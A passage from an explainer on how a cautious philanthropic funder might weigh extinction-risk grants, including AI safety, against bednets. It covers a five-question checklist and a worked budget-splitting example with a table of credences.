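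Malaria programs can also fail together. GiveWell warns that expected cuts by the US President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund threaten programs in many places at once. But many programs would still save lives in a bad year for malaria funding.

Grants against extinction are different because they all try to prevent the same event. Suppose 10,000 AI safety grants of $1 million each together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. There is a 1% chance that they save everyone and a 99% chance that they make no difference to whether humanity survives. More grants may raise the 1% chance, but no number of grants can turn it into a guarantee of saving 1% of humanity.

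AI grants may also depend on the same facts, such as how hard alignment is. Rethink Priorities notes that in AI policy, where several organizations try to influence the same governments, one bad intervention can damage the others' prospects. It considers this less of a problem for global health, where programs work in different ways and in very different countries.

Looking at the whole field does make the probability seem less extreme. A single grant in this example has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, which many people would dismiss as negligible. All 10,000 grants together have a 1% chance of saving everyone alive, which few people would ignore. But the $10 billion could instead have saved 2 million people through bednets, so the size of the budget again cancels out of the comparison.

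A cautious funder therefore can't rely on the long run to justify work to prevent extinction. Only uncertainty about value entirely outside the field could override caution about the world here.

### Five questions to ask about a project

A funder can apply the background argument by asking these questions in order:

1. **Is the funder cautious about the total value of the world?** If not, the background argument doesn't apply. A funder who is cautious about their own difference should decide whether to assess it grant by grant or over a whole portfolio. A risk-neutral funder needs only the next question.
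2. **Does the project have higher expected value than the best alternative the funder would actually support?** If not, the argument gives no reason to choose it, and a cautious funder should choose the alternative.
3. **Is the background wide enough for the project's chance of success?** If not, the funder may choose either option, according to their own attitude to risk.
4. **Is the background independent of the project?** If not, the funder should model the two together, since caution can then count for or against the project.
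5. **Are the odds of harm low enough?** If not, caution is a legitimate reason to refuse. The funder could look for a version of the project that is less likely to backfire.

If every answer is yes, caution about the world is not a reason to refuse the project.

Suppose a $1 million grant has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction, and the alternative is saving 200 people. If only people alive today count, the grant saves 82 lives in expectation and fails question 2. If 10^16 future lives count, it passes easily. The grant fails question 3 if the background interquartile range is 10^9 life equivalents, but passes if it is 10^12.

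Question 4 depends on how much of that background uncertainty rests on facts that also affect the grant. Question 5 is harder. An IQR of 10^12 is far too narrow if the 10^16 future lives might go as badly as they could go well. The argument therefore requires this grant only if the funder can practically rule out that possibility or has much wider background uncertainty.

### An illustrative budget

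Most funders will be unsure of some answers. Consider a funder with $10 million to divide between bednets and an extinction-risk project. The project has clearly higher expected value and low enough odds of harm, so only three conditions are in doubt. The funder has a credence of:

- 0.5 that caution should be about the world rather than the funder's own difference;
- 0.6 that the background is wide enough, if the first condition holds;
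- 0.5 that the background is independent enough, if the other two hold.

The probability that the argument applies is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Suppose the funder, out of caution, prefers bednets whenever a condition fails. If the funder splits the budget in proportion to the probabilities, $1.5 million goes to the extinction-risk project and $8.5 million to bednets. If the funder instead acts only on the more probable verdict, the whole budget goes to bednets.

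The table varies the credences one at a time, then all together.

| Credences | Probability that the argument applies | Extinction-risk project, proportional split | Extinction-risk project, more probable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15% | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Attitude lowered to 0.2 | 6% | $0.6 million | $0 |
| Attitude raised to 0.8 | 24% | $2.4 million | $0 |
| Background lowered to 0.3 | 7.5% | $0.75 million | $0 |
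| Background raised to 0.9 | 22.5% | $2.25 million | $0 |
| Independence lowered to 0.1 | 3% | $0.3 million | $0 |
| Independence raised to 0.8 | 24% | $2.4 million | $0 |
| All three at 0.8 | 51.2% | $5.12 million | $10 million |

Because the credences multiply, even complete certainty about one condition would raise the overall credence to at most 30%. The argument is more likely than not to apply only if the funder is fairly confident of all three conditions.

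If the funder follows the most probable view, the result also depends on how the views are divided. Suppose all three credences are 0.7, so the argument applies with probability 0.343. If the funder compares "applies" with "doesn't apply", bednets win. But the funder could treat each way of failing as a separate view. The attitude condition fails with probability 0.3, the attitude condition holds but the background condition fails with probability 0.21, and only the independence condition fails with probability 0.147. The most probable view is then that all three conditions hold, and the whole budget goes to the extinction-risk project. A proportional split avoids this problem because it depends only on the total probability behind each verdict.

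Some funders already divide money roughly this way. Coefficient Giving finds several worldviews plausible, none clearly better than the others, and divides its resources among them (*Worldview Diversification*). Berger adds that putting animals, people and the future of humanity on a single scale usually leads to all-or-nothing allocations. But a proportional split is a compromise between views, and neither expected value nor the dominance principle requires it.

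Weighting each view by its stakes as well as its probability gives a very different answer. In the Donor Compass example, a donor gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical attitude and 20% to risk neutrality. Splitting $10 million in proportion to those credences gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Averaging the scores gives all $10 million to biosecurity, because its score under risk neutrality is so large. Averaging doesn't favor every project meant to reduce extinction risk, since the AI fund's average score is about −2×10^31.

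In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) finds the same sensitivity on a larger scale. A funder with one set of beliefs could give at least 75% of the money to any one of global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks, depending on the method for combining views. The choice of method can therefore matter more than whether the funder's credence in independence is 0.5 or 0.8.

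The 15% is also not the probability that the extinction-risk project is the right choice, because a funder may have some credence in plain risk neutrality, which supports the project whatever the background is. With 20% credence in risk neutrality and the original credences for the remaining 80%, the project's share under a proportional split is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 32%.

Diminishing returns can justify splitting a budget even without any doubt about risk. In the Donor Compass example, which uses one risk-neutral worldview, a $10 million budget goes entirely to biosecurity, but a $100 million budget is split, with 60% going to biosecurity and 40% to nuclear safety.

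### Common mistakes

One mistake is to treat permission as obligation. Showing that dominance allows a funder to make an AI grant, or to refuse one, doesn't show that the funder should do so.

Another mistake is to use the argument to skip the expected-value estimate. A funder who doubts that a research program will work needs better evidence about the program or a lower estimate, and talking about distant galaxies doesn't resolve that doubt.

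Advisers can also misapply the argument to donors who don't share its aim. Rethink Priorities observes that many people are drawn to effective altruism because they want to be highly confident that they themselves are doing good. Uncertainty about the rest of the world gives these donors no reason to take more risk.
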